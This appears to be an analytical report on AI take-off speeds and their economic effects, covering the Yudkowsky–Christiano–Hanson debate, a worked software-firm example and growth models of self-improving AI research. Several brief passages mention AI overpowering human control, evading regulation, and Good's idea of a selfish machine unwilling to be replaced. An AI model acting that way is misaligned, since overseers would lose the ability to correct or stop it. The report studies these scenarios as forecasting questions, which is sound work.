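# Could a sudden AI take-off destroy existing economic value instead of gradually adding to it?

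## What a take-off is, and what it would mean to destroy economic value

A take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from being roughly as useful as a human worker to being far more capable than any human. Nobody knows whether one will happen or how long it would last. A short take-off would surprise firms, workers and investors who had planned for a world without it, and some writers on AI and finance fear that it would destroy more value than it created, at least for a time. Earlier technologies also ruined firms and trades, but mostly over decades, while total production kept growing. Software company shares fell in 2026, which has made the worry more concrete.

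The worry combines the question of how fast AI capability rises with the question of what happens to the value of existing firms, skills and equipment. These need separate answers because a very fast rise need not destroy value, and even a slow one can ruin particular owners and workers.

### Measuring a take-off

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes a take-off as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. This description doesn't specify how long the change takes. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a take-off fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Hardly any argument about the economy depends on timescales as short as minutes or as long as centuries, so a coarser division is more useful here. In this report, a take-off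 is sudden if it lasts from a few months to a few years, and gradual if it lasts a decade or more. A take-off of six or seven years falls in between.

Measuring how long a take-off lasts also requires defining its start and end. Bostrom counted from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work of human professionals across the board, to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans at nearly all of it. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls both terms slippery and prefers to measure a take-off by what AI does in the outside world. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson uses endpoints that are easier to measure. His take-off runs from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily"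 means that switching the task to AI would be profitable and would take less than a year of work. The full report, published by Open Philanthropy, weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, so tasks on which firms spent more count for more.

Other writers define take-off speed by economic growth instead. Paul Christiano, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), calls a take-off slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" take-off would be fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, while an economy growing at 2 percent takes 35 years to double. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the word confuses how smooth the path is with how soon it arrives, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead.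 The distinction matters because a smooth take-off could still be fast. Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance to a take-off of under a year even if AI improved without any discontinuity, meaning a jump well above the earlier trend.

Writers have not settled on a shared vocabulary. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected six decades of definitions, beginning with the "intelligence explosion" of 1965, and found that writers coined most of the terms and never used them again. Numerical thresholds also differ. In Cunningham's collection, the economist William Nordhaus sets the threshold for an economic break at growth above 20 percent a year, while Davidson, in an earlier report, sets it at 30 percent.

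If we define a take-off by economic growth, for example as a period in which output doubles very fast, then no take-off can shrink output, regardless of the evidence. To ask whether a take-off could destroy value, it makes more sense to define it by what AI can do and leave its effect on the economy open.

Davidson also distinguishes a capabilities take-off from an impact take-off. His best guess in 2023, which he said he was not confident of, was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, but that businesses would take about ten years to go from using AI in 20 percent of economic tasks to using it in more than 95 percent. This assumes that the AI does what people intend. If it does not, he expects the order to reverse, because the impact of AI systems that overpowered human control would no longer depend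 on anyone deciding to adopt them. That would destroy value in a much more literal sense than in the economic arguments, which mostly assume that people still own firms, hire workers and buy things.

Cotra compares views that differ on how far AI capability could get ahead of its visible effects. On what she calls the classic fast view, AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly improves until a flood of new machines and materials comes afterwards. On the slow view, the feedback loop requires automating factories and chip plants as well as research, so people outside the AI companies see the take-off coming, though it still takes only some years. According to Planned Obsolescence, many sceptics expect no take-off at all, only AI that modestly speeds up research or keeps it from slowing down. These views have very different economic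 consequences, even where their adherents agree on when AGI arrives.

### What there is to lose

"Economic value" covers several things, and they can move in opposite directions. Output is the goods and services an economy produces in a period, usually a year. Income is what people and firms receive for producing it, as wages, profits, rent and interest. Across the whole economy, income equals output, because whatever a buyer pays becomes someone's income. Asset value is what a claim on future income, such as a share or a house, would sell for today. In principle, investors calculate it by adding up the income they expect and discounting later years, since a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now. A company's shares can therefore lose half their value in an afternoon while its factory produces as much as before.

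Buyers usually value a product at more than they pay for it. Economists call the difference consumer surplus. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), a guide to weighing the costs and benefits of federal programmes, treats it as the best measure of a programme's total benefit to society where analysts can calculate it. Suppose a driver would have paid $50 for a road map that costs $20, which gives her a surplus of $30. If a free map of the same quality appears, her surplus rises to $50 and the publisher loses the sale, but only the publisher's loss appears in any company's accounts.

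In the same guide, OMB tells analysts to leave pure transfers out of the total and to report separately who gained and who lost. A transfer is a loss to one party that matches a gain to another, so it does not change the total. A real loss lowers the total because it is output or welfare that nobody receives, such as the work a dismissed clerk would have done while she looks for another job, or the use of an office that stands empty. Transfers can still be harmful, since adding up dollars gives the same weight to a dollar the clerk loses and a dollar a wealthy customer saves, and many people would not weigh them equally.

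A change is mainly a reallocation when staff and equipment move to new uses and income moves to new owners with little waste. Changes can be fast or slow, with large or small losses, which gives four combinations. The examples here are invented.

| | Mainly real loss | Mainly reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | Within two years AI takes over most office work, the displaced staff find nothing else, and total output falls. | Within two years AI makes legal advice nearly free; law firms close, clients pay less, and the lawyers soon find other work. |
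| **Gradual** | Over fifteen years AI takes over clerical work town by town, and many of the clerks never work again. | Over fifteen years AI replaces translation agencies, and most translators change trades or retire at the usual age. |

Joseph Schumpeter (1950), in *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy*, first published in 1942, used the term creative destruction for technical change that ruins some producers as it enriches the economy. He thought it "the essential fact about capitalism". He argued that competition from new products and methods matters more than ordinary price competition because it threatens the existence of established firms, while price competition only reduces their profit margins. The small shopkeeper's main rival was the department store, and later the supermarket, more than the shop next door. Schumpeter added in a footnote that the upheavals come in rushes, separated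 by quieter periods in which the economy absorbs the results, and he insisted on judging the process over decades or centuries. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026), a teaching essay, applies the idea to AI and predicts unprecedented prosperity in the long run, with difficult adjustment in the short and medium run. That may well be right, but the essay asserts it as a general pattern without testing it. The pattern also comes from changes that left the economy time to absorb them, which a sudden take-off might not.

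### A software firm loses its customers

A small example with made-up numbers keeps these quantities apart. Customers pay a software firm $100m a year for a product. Supplying it takes $20m of resources, meaning staff and equipment, so the firm makes a profit of $80m. Investors value the firm at 15 times its profit, or $1.2bn. (A multiple of 15 is what a buyer would pay for a steady income that lasts for ever if she wanted a return of about 6.7 percent a year.)

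Now AI lets the customers make the same product for themselves with $10m of resources, so they stop buying it. The firm loses its $80m profit, and its shares lose $1.2bn in value. If investors see the change coming, the share value falls before the profit does, perhaps before any customer has left.

The customers, meanwhile, save $90m a year. Of this, $80m is a transfer from the shareholders, who used to receive it as profit. The other $10m is a real gain, because the product now takes $10m of resources instead of $20m, which frees the rest to produce something else. Consumer surplus rises by the whole $90m. If the customers had been willing to pay up to $130m, for example, their surplus would rise from $30m to $120m. At the same multiple of 15, the saving is worth $1.35bn, more than the shareholders lost, but it may not show up in any share price. It won't if the customers are households,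 or if they are companies that competition forces to pass the saving on to their own customers through lower prices.

So $1.2bn of asset value can vanish with no fall in output. Official statistics may not quickly show whether economic value has been destroyed. A $100m sale drops out of the record, and what replaces it depends on how customers spend their savings and how well statisticians measure the price of software that people make for themselves. Schumpeter also saw this difficulty, noting that a new product can satisfy an old want far more cheaply without any change in recorded prices.

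Calling the whole $80m a transfer could leave out a loss, because part of that profit may have been the reward for developing the product. OMB's guide tells analysts to ignore sunk costs, which is correct for the existing product, since the programmers' past years are gone whatever happens to the shares. But losing the reward could affect future products. Schumpeter thought that the occasional very large profit drew capital into untried ventures. If investors come to expect that AI will copy any new program within months, they may fund fewer of them, and the programs that nobody writes would be a real loss. Cheaper development would encourage more new programs, and we can't tell from the example alone which effect is larger.

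The $10m gain also depends on the $20m of staff and equipment that the firm no longer needs being put to work elsewhere. OMB tells analysts to treat resources in general as likely to be fully employed, which is reasonable for judging a road or a dam in normal times. If the staff and equipment stand idle instead, customers are $90m better off than in the year before the change, shareholders are $80m worse off, and the idle workers and the owners of the idle equipment are $20m worse off. The economy is then $10m a year worse off than before, because making the software draws $10m of resources away from other uses while the $20m released produces nothing. Once other employers take on all of the staff and equipment at their old value, the economy is $10m a year better off.

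Gains and losses balance when half of the released resources are back in use. They also balance if all of the resources are re-employed at half their old value, so obsolete skills can wipe out the gain even when everybody has a job.

This is where speed comes in. Suppose that customers either all switch to AI at once, or switch in four equal steps over four years. Suppose also that other employers have room for only so much of the released staff and equipment each year, starting in the first. Over five years, without discounting, the economy's total gain or loss compared with no change would be:

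| Room elsewhere for released resources | All switch at once | Switch over four years |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | +$50m | +$35m |
| $5m a year | +$20m | +$35m |
| $2m a year | −$20m | −$5m |

With no limit, the sudden change is better because the saving starts sooner. With room for $5m a year, the gradual change is better because nobody waits for a new job. With room for only $2m a year, both changes lose money over the five years, and the sudden one loses four times as much. The technology and the final saving are the same in all six cases. The results differ because of how quickly the old resources are released compared with how quickly the rest of the economy can use them. The gap between those two speeds would be far wider if a thousand firms released their staff in the same year and all those workers looked to the same few employers for jobs.

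Schumpeter insisted on the long view, but he also wrote that rapid change can disorganise an industry so badly that it inflicts "functionless losses" and creates "avoidable unemployment". He saw no point in preserving obsolescent industries for ever, but he thought it worth trying to make their decline orderly, because a sudden collapse might spread and depress the wider economy. His remedy was to tolerate some cartels and other restraints on competition during a depression, which few economists would now accept. He offered no measurements of how much of the damage was avoidable, and he conceded that one can have only a very imperfect idea of how past upheavals would have gone without such restraints.

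## Arguments for a sudden jump and for a gradual rise

The debate about how fast a take-off would go is much older than any AI system that could start one. For decades there was little to measure, so writers reasoned from analogies with evolution, industry and nuclear physics. Most wrote about what machines could do and said little about markets or jobs. Still, each view of take-off speed implies something about how much warning firms, workers and investors would get.

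### Good's missing step and the debate of 2008

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the original argument for a sudden take-off in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

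I. J. Good assumed that each improvement leads to another of comparable size. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, the successor does the same, and so on. After fifty generations, capability has grown more than a hundredfold. Now suppose each generation finds the next step harder, so the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. Capability never gets more than about 21 percent above where it started. Good's premise that each machine can design a better one holds in both cases. Economists have since built growth models to work out which conditions lead to each result.

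Good (1962) considered one way the chain of machines designing better machines might break: a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. That deals with the machine's motives, but the design work could still get harder.

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, publicly debated AI take-off. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies and each invention making others possible, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. Growth would therefore spread across many firms. Yudkowsky thought one project could pull ahead quickly, because an AI that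 redesigned its own thinking would not have to wait for other inventors.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether a leading project can keep its lead. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post from a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, lists conditions that affect this, including easy trade in code and other improvements, which lets rivals catch up, and very high fixed costs for building advanced AI, which keep the number of rivals small. So far the outcome lies between the two predictions. In 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw "two, maybe three" companies forming an oligopoly at the frontier, which is more than one but far fewer than Hanson's view suggests.

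### Christiano's economic test

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, which supplied the test of a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling, also argues for the slower path. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so someone will have very powerful AI before anyone has incredibly powerful AI. Christiano also argues that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much, trained an AI that would merely transform the world, and collected six months of enormous profits.

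Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021. Yudkowsky objected that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the impact. He said that no earlier company had most of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value, and that no cryptocurrency handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. He has a point about rivals, but Amazon itself took many years to grow and booksellers could watch it happen, so an invention without a close predecessor can still give plenty of warning.

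Even a "slow" take-off might give little warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple calculation, which assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, total output would grow by about 2, 7, 20 and 50 percent. With a little growth in human output, total output would double over those four years, so the take-off counts as slow. Yet a firm that noticed something unusual only after the 7 percent year would have two years left before the one-year doubling began.

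*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarises the main positions roughly as follows, adding a sceptic for comparison.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI improving AI lead to an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Is there a jump around human level even without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How does the economy grow once advanced AI has matured? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles over years or longer |
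| Do many comparable AI systems exist? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hanson usually favors the gradual view, but an economy that doubled every few months would leave existing businesses very little time to adapt.

Christiano later restated the disagreement in terms of revenue. On the gradual view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the sudden view, they earn less before then. He did not know how much less, so as a rough guess he spread the probability evenly over the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. He estimated that large general-purpose AI models would earn about $1 billion in 2023, which is two factors of ten above the bottom of that range. Revenue at that level rules out a third of the possibilities on the sudden view but is expected on the gradual view, so it multiplies the odds in favor of the gradual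 view by 1.5. At $100 billion the factor would be 3. The largest AI companies now each earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so the factor should be close to 3 today.

One critic answered that a belief in sudden take-off implies nothing about the revenue of ordinary AI, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. Anyone could have foreseen that ordinary AI would earn some billions, because translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry. Christiano replied that whoever predicts a sudden take-off must also believe that weaker AI will not transform the world first, so high enough revenue would be evidence against their view. Both points seem right. But both sides could have expected AI revenue to reach $100 billion, which is only about a thousandth of world output, so revenue in the trillions would be much stronger evidence.

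### How a jump might happen

Yudkowsky expects a jump mainly because some abilities may appear only when every part is in place. Evolution selected human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, but the same brains can also build nuclear plants. Chimpanzees share most of that brain design and can't get a tenth of the way to building a nuclear plant. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls this a case of "missing gears" and gives copying a human brain into a computer as a likely example, since 99 percent of that work would probably yield far less than 99 percent of the ability.

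Christiano answered that engineers try to make AI useful, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. He argued that if general intelligence is so valuable, designers will accept a slow or expensive version, so it will arrive early and weak. Yudkowsky found this plausible but not decisive, because a company could give the weak version a hundred times more compute as soon as it looked exciting. The two sides disagree about how long the weak version would last, and the comparison with chimpanzees provides little evidence about that.

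The number of breakthroughs still to come also matters. If AI needs only a few more, the last could be a very large step, but if it needs dozens of similar size, the last will hardly stand out. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* suggests counting fewer than 10 as few and 10 to 100 as an intermediate number, but it leaves open what counts as a breakthrough, so the numbers are hard to use.

A jump could also come from a hardware overhang, the term researchers use for computing power that already exists but can't be put to full use until a better algorithm is found. If the first human-level AI needs only a small part of its owner's chips, the owner can immediately run many copies or a much larger version. Yudkowsky imagines a working artificial brain that its owners make 100 times larger by adding 100 times as many chips, and that runs some thoughts 10,000 times faster.

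Christiano replies that people make big leaps mainly in neglected fields, where nobody has yet spent much money. For instance, a large team at the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, whereas earlier Go programs had come from individual programmers. By the time AI is close to transforming the economy, he expects the industry to have invested trillions of dollars and used up the easy gains. This is convincing for methods that researchers already know, but less so for a method nobody has found yet, because every new data centre adds hardware that could run it.

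People may also hold up the whole process until machines take over their last task. The economist Matt Clancy and the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu debated this in *The Great Inflection* (2023). Clancy compares innovation to an assembly line, where the slowest worker sets the pace. Machines could do half of the tasks almost instantly without speeding up the whole process if the people they replaced stood idle. If those people moved to the remaining tasks, progress would take half as long. Besiroglu points out that severe bottlenecks may make the eventual change more sudden, because potential productivity gains accumulate and then arrive all at once when machines can do the last tasks.

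Whether full automation brings a sudden jump depends on whether displaced workers can help with the work that remains. In a hypothetical project, ten teams of researchers each need a month for their part, and AI learns to do nine of the parts almost instantly. If the nine displaced teams cannot help the tenth, the project still takes a month, and automating the last part brings a huge jump. If all ten teams can share the last part, the project already takes only about three days, so most of the time is saved before full automation. Christiano expects something like the second case, in which people add only modestly to output by the time they leave the process completely.

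Clancy thinks the historical record favours steady growth, since US growth stayed at around 2 percent a year through a century of automation. Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes elsewhere, while AI might take over many tasks at once. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's annual growth rate, sustained for a decade. If AI automates most human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at 65 percent, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent. AI research might also be fully automated before the rest of the economy is. Partly for this reason, Davidson gave about a 25 percent chance of a take-off lasting under a year, assuming AGI arrives this century.

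Finally, a company might use a system internally long before releasing it. Yudkowsky expects the decisive AI to be a research prototype, since prototypes tend to be well ahead of anything a company can sell. Progress could then be smooth inside the company and still look like a jump from outside. When he and Christiano discussed Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had recently announced, Yudkowsky compared it with the coding assistants already available, and it seemed like a sudden jump. Christiano saw a fairly smooth curve in how such models improved as developers enlarged them. How progress looks from outside matters more for the economy, because rival firms can't prepare for a system they haven't heard of.

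The usual reply is that a company that keeps a useful system secret gives up revenue, and a competitor may release something similar. But Christiano allows one exception, in which a long delay in using AI could lead to a jump. He thinks a sudden take-off is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing.

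### How much friction self-improvement meets

Christiano also wrote that before AI is great at improving itself, it will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops don't work that way, citing nuclear chain reactions. A reaction dies out if each neutron produces on average 0.999 new ones, but at 1.001 it grows exponentially until something stops it. Even then, the number of neutrons takes about 700 generations to double. A generation in a reactor lasts a tiny fraction of a second, whereas an AI company may need weeks or months to train and test a new model. Christiano therefore expected AI to overtake human researchers when its abilities were doubling in roughly a year, and saw no reason why this would happen only once they doubled in seconds.

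In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models now help to build their successors, but he expects friction to make progress look more linear than exponential. He argues that a take-off driven by self-improvement requires AI to keep improving itself, to make larger improvements each time, and to lose no efficiency along the way. He thinks all three assumptions fail in practice.

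He argues in part that AI agents are good at improving one number at a time, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers balance many goals at once. In his experience, over 90 percent of the difficulty in refining a trained model lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He also recalls that people were excited about software meant to automate model design while he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job.

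Lambert also sees diminishing returns to running more agents. One researcher can usefully direct three or four, and some can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Similar models tend to produce similar solutions. He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which implies that if a tenth of a job can't run in parallel, no number of workers can make the job more than ten times faster. People also still decide which projects get computing power, and he doubts that a company would hand billions of dollars' worth of it entirely to AI models for their own experiments.

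Lambert knows the work, but he doesn't measure the losses he describes. Several of the frictions he lists also depend on people supervising the agents or allocating the budget, which companies could decide to change. A tenfold speed-up would be enormous even if it were the maximum. Lambert expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, so his argument against a fast take-off offers little reassurance to people whose jobs AI can already do.

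### What the two views mean for existing value

On the gradual view, people can adjust before the largest changes come. Students avoid trades in which AI is improving, firms stop signing long leases for offices they may not need, and lenders ask for more security. Share prices of threatened companies fall in stages as their customers leave. Shareholders may eventually lose just as much as they would in a sudden take-off, but fewer workers and buildings stand idle.

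A sudden jump takes away the time to adapt, and would probably hit share prices first and wages later. Slow adoption of the new AI would give workers some of that time back. Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep useful AI out of much of the economy until an AI arrives that can get around it. If he is right, the protected firms would keep their value for longer but have less practice in adapting.

The same existing businesses could fail whether one company makes the jump or several do, but different people would gain. If one company gets far ahead, its owners may collect most of the gains, and an investor who spread her savings over the whole stock market might own little or none of that company. If many firms have similar systems, competition passes more of the gains to customers.

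Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until an AI suddenly kills everyone, which is hardly an economic forecast. The fear of a sudden economic loss is about a middle case, in which an AI makes many firms and skills obsolete at once but leaves people alive. Few of the classic arguments describe that case in any detail.

### What events have tested

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find predictions about the period before a take-off on which they differed. They did disagree about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 percent and Yudkowsky at more than 16. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave only a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes how both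 companies announced gold-level results in July 2025. OpenAI claimed that its experimental model relied only on general-purpose techniques.

That result supports Yudkowsky's view, but only by a factor of about two, the ratio between his odds and Christiano's. It is also better evidence about timing than about jumps, since AI could win a gold medal early through smooth progress that was faster than Christiano expected. Christiano had said beforehand that such a result might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent.

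Christiano did better on coding. In 2021 he predicted that coding assistants would be poor at first and then slightly better, and that programming would become much faster well before any take-off was complete. Lambert's description of engineering work in 2026 fits this well. Spending has also risen, as Christiano expected. He estimated in 2021 that AI research and development spending was around $10 billion a year and predicted that it would reach trillions. Companies now spend hundreds of billions a year on AI data centres, though this is a different category of spending, so the comparison is only rough.

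Nobody has yet seen what happens when AI takes over the last human step in research, and world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. Ordinary growth doesn't count against Yudkowsky, who expects it to continue until a sudden take-off. But he said that trillions of dollars in AI spending and revenue before then sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, so if AI companies earn that much before a take-off, he will have been wrong about something important.

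## Growth models of AI research that speeds itself up

Good's argument depends on whether each improvement to a machine makes the next one easier or harder to find. Economists faced a similar puzzle in ordinary research. Rich countries employed more and more researchers during the twentieth century, yet their growth rates did not rise to match. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that explains this, and much of the recent work on AI improving AI starts from it.

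### From human researchers to AI researchers

The philosopher Toby Ord restates the equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is its yearly increase, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because some repeat each other's work and others spend their time coordinating. The exponent β (beta), which is above zero, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve.

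Technology can therefore grow at a steady percentage rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing, and its growth rate is then λ/β times theirs. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, a research workforce that grows by 4 percent a year sustains technological growth of 2 percent a year. Jones suggested that better technology had let the population increase, which supplied the extra researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. Suppose AI systems can do research as well as people, and let A now stand for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a company gets from each unit of compute. If C is the company's compute, its research labour is C × A, so a company that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. With compute fixed, the equation becomes:

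dA/dt = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

The constant k combines all the terms that don't change. A gain in efficiency adds researchers, which speeds up progress by an amount that depends on λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which slows progress by an amount that depends on β. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and progress accelerates. If β is larger, progress slows in percentage terms even though AI does all the work. Many economists use the ratio λ/β instead of r, with the same threshold of 1. They can estimate this ratio from historical data because it equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

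Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes one year. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, which gives these results:

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | 20 years | No limit |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | No limit |
| 1.05 | 0.97 years | 0.73 years | 8.6 years | 29 years |
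| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |

At r = 1.2 the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 7.7 years. This is a singularity, where a mathematical model reaches infinity in finite time. At r = 0.8 each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last, and there is no singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation may accurately describe part of the path until some limit intervenes.

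The threshold matters less for the first few years than for the distant future. An eightfold gain in efficiency takes about 2.6 years at r = 1.2 and 3.5 years at r = 0.8. A firm that such a gain would ruin gets less than a year of extra warning in the slower case, and the length of the first doubling matters much more to it. The rows for r = 1 and r = 1.05 are also hard to tell apart in practice, since they differ by only 1.4 years after a thousandfold improvement.

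Another difficulty is what A measures. In this model AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a reason the model might instead overestimate progress. If only the quantity of research labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the early work on OpenAI's GPT models, and that is hard to believe. The paper's alternative model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. A company could then have millions of AI researchers and still be held up by tasks that none of them can do.

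### The time each cycle takes

The equation treats progress as continuous, as if each tiny gain in efficiency immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a model before it can help develop its successor. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. I. J. Good's chain of machines also had such rounds, but he did not discuss how long they would take.

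Growth is much slower if progress comes in separate cycles. Suppose A starts at 1, r is 2 and k is 1 per year. In the continuous model, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the company instead completes one cycle a year, and each cycle adds A² to A, then A is only 2 after one year. It then rises to 6, 42 and 1,806, and after five years it is about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite on every date, however steeply the gains rise, because a finite number of cycles can only produce a finite amount of progress.

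A singularity therefore requires infinitely many cycles in a limited time, so the cycle time has to fall towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. If successive cycles take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. If the first cycle takes a year and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Ord proves that a singularity then follows as long as A grows without bound, even if every cycle adds only the same small amount.

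He takes an early example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AIs might take over the research that makes computers faster. If they double computer speed in two years, they then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The model reaches a singularity after four years.

Ord thinks real cycle times are very unlikely to get close to zero. Engineers may need decades to replace the machines that print today's most advanced chips, and AI companies need months to develop a better method of training. An AI agent can take only seconds to rewrite the software that organises its work, but it would probably soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same. Ord therefore regards faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity as the default case when AI progress feeds on itself.

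In one version of this, each cycle raises efficiency by, say, 10 percent and takes people six months, so efficiency grows by 21 percent a year. AI then takes over more of the work until a cycle takes one month, and the growth rate rises as the cycles get shorter. Once they reach their minimum length, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate, more than tripling every year. It later levels off as the company runs out of possible improvements.

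*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about cycle length with a different model, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In this model, feedback can fade from cycle to cycle, build up, or build up and then stop as research becomes more difficult. The paper also finds that companies can accelerate together when none could do so alone, because each benefits from improvements that the others share. In that case, tracking only the leading company would be a poor way to predict progress.

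Neither result rules out very fast progress. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and then sped it up no further, companies would still achieve a decade of progress each year. He also shows that a few years of data can't confirm or rule out a singularity, because it depends on how cycle times and gains behave indefinitely. Growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after would look explosive, but it would never reach infinity if that pattern continued. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long their cycles take.

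### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

The equation with r assumes that AI improves only software and that the stock of chips stays the same. But AI could also help design better chips, and a richer economy could afford more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that includes these feedback loops. Three of its four authors are economists, and Davidson also produced the estimates of take-off length given earlier.

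In the technological loops, better software provides more AI labour for research on chips, and better chips run more AI labour for research on software. In the economic loops, higher output lets firms and investors pay for more chips and research, which raises output again. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the loops together outweigh the diminishing returns. For that to happen, each dollar spent on running AI has to eventually bring back more than a dollar of output.

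This allows explosive growth even if software research can't sustain it alone. Suppose r is a little below 1, so that progress on a fixed stock of chips would gradually slow as problems got harder. If the AI researchers' work also makes chips cheaper, the company can run more AI researchers than its software gains alone would allow, which may be enough to keep progress accelerating. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, gives rough probabilities that each loop would sustain acceleration, based on judgement rather than data. They are about 50 percent for the software loop alone, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for the production of more chips.

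In the model that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues present in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the threshold for explosive growth depends on labour's share of income, how fast ideas get harder to find in each field, and the share of tasks AI has taken over. If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, the economy's long-run growth rate doubles at 8 percent and growth becomes explosive at 13 percent. Ideas are getting harder to find much more slowly in chip research than in other fields, so automating a task there does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services.

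Their best-known result comes from a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI. If AI does all research on software and 5 percent of the tasks in the rest of the economy, the model reaches a singularity within six years. The six years don't include the time needed to develop AI that can do all that research. Most of the growth in a model of this kind comes near the end of the period, so the economy might look fairly normal for the first few years.

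Both the 13 percent and the six years depend on the strong assumption that tasks combine in the Cobb–Douglas form, a standard formula in which more of one input can always raise output, however little there is of the others. If AI does half of the work by value and does a hundred times as much of it, output rises tenfold. If AI does ten thousand times as much, output rises a hundredfold, and the tasks left to humans never set a limit.

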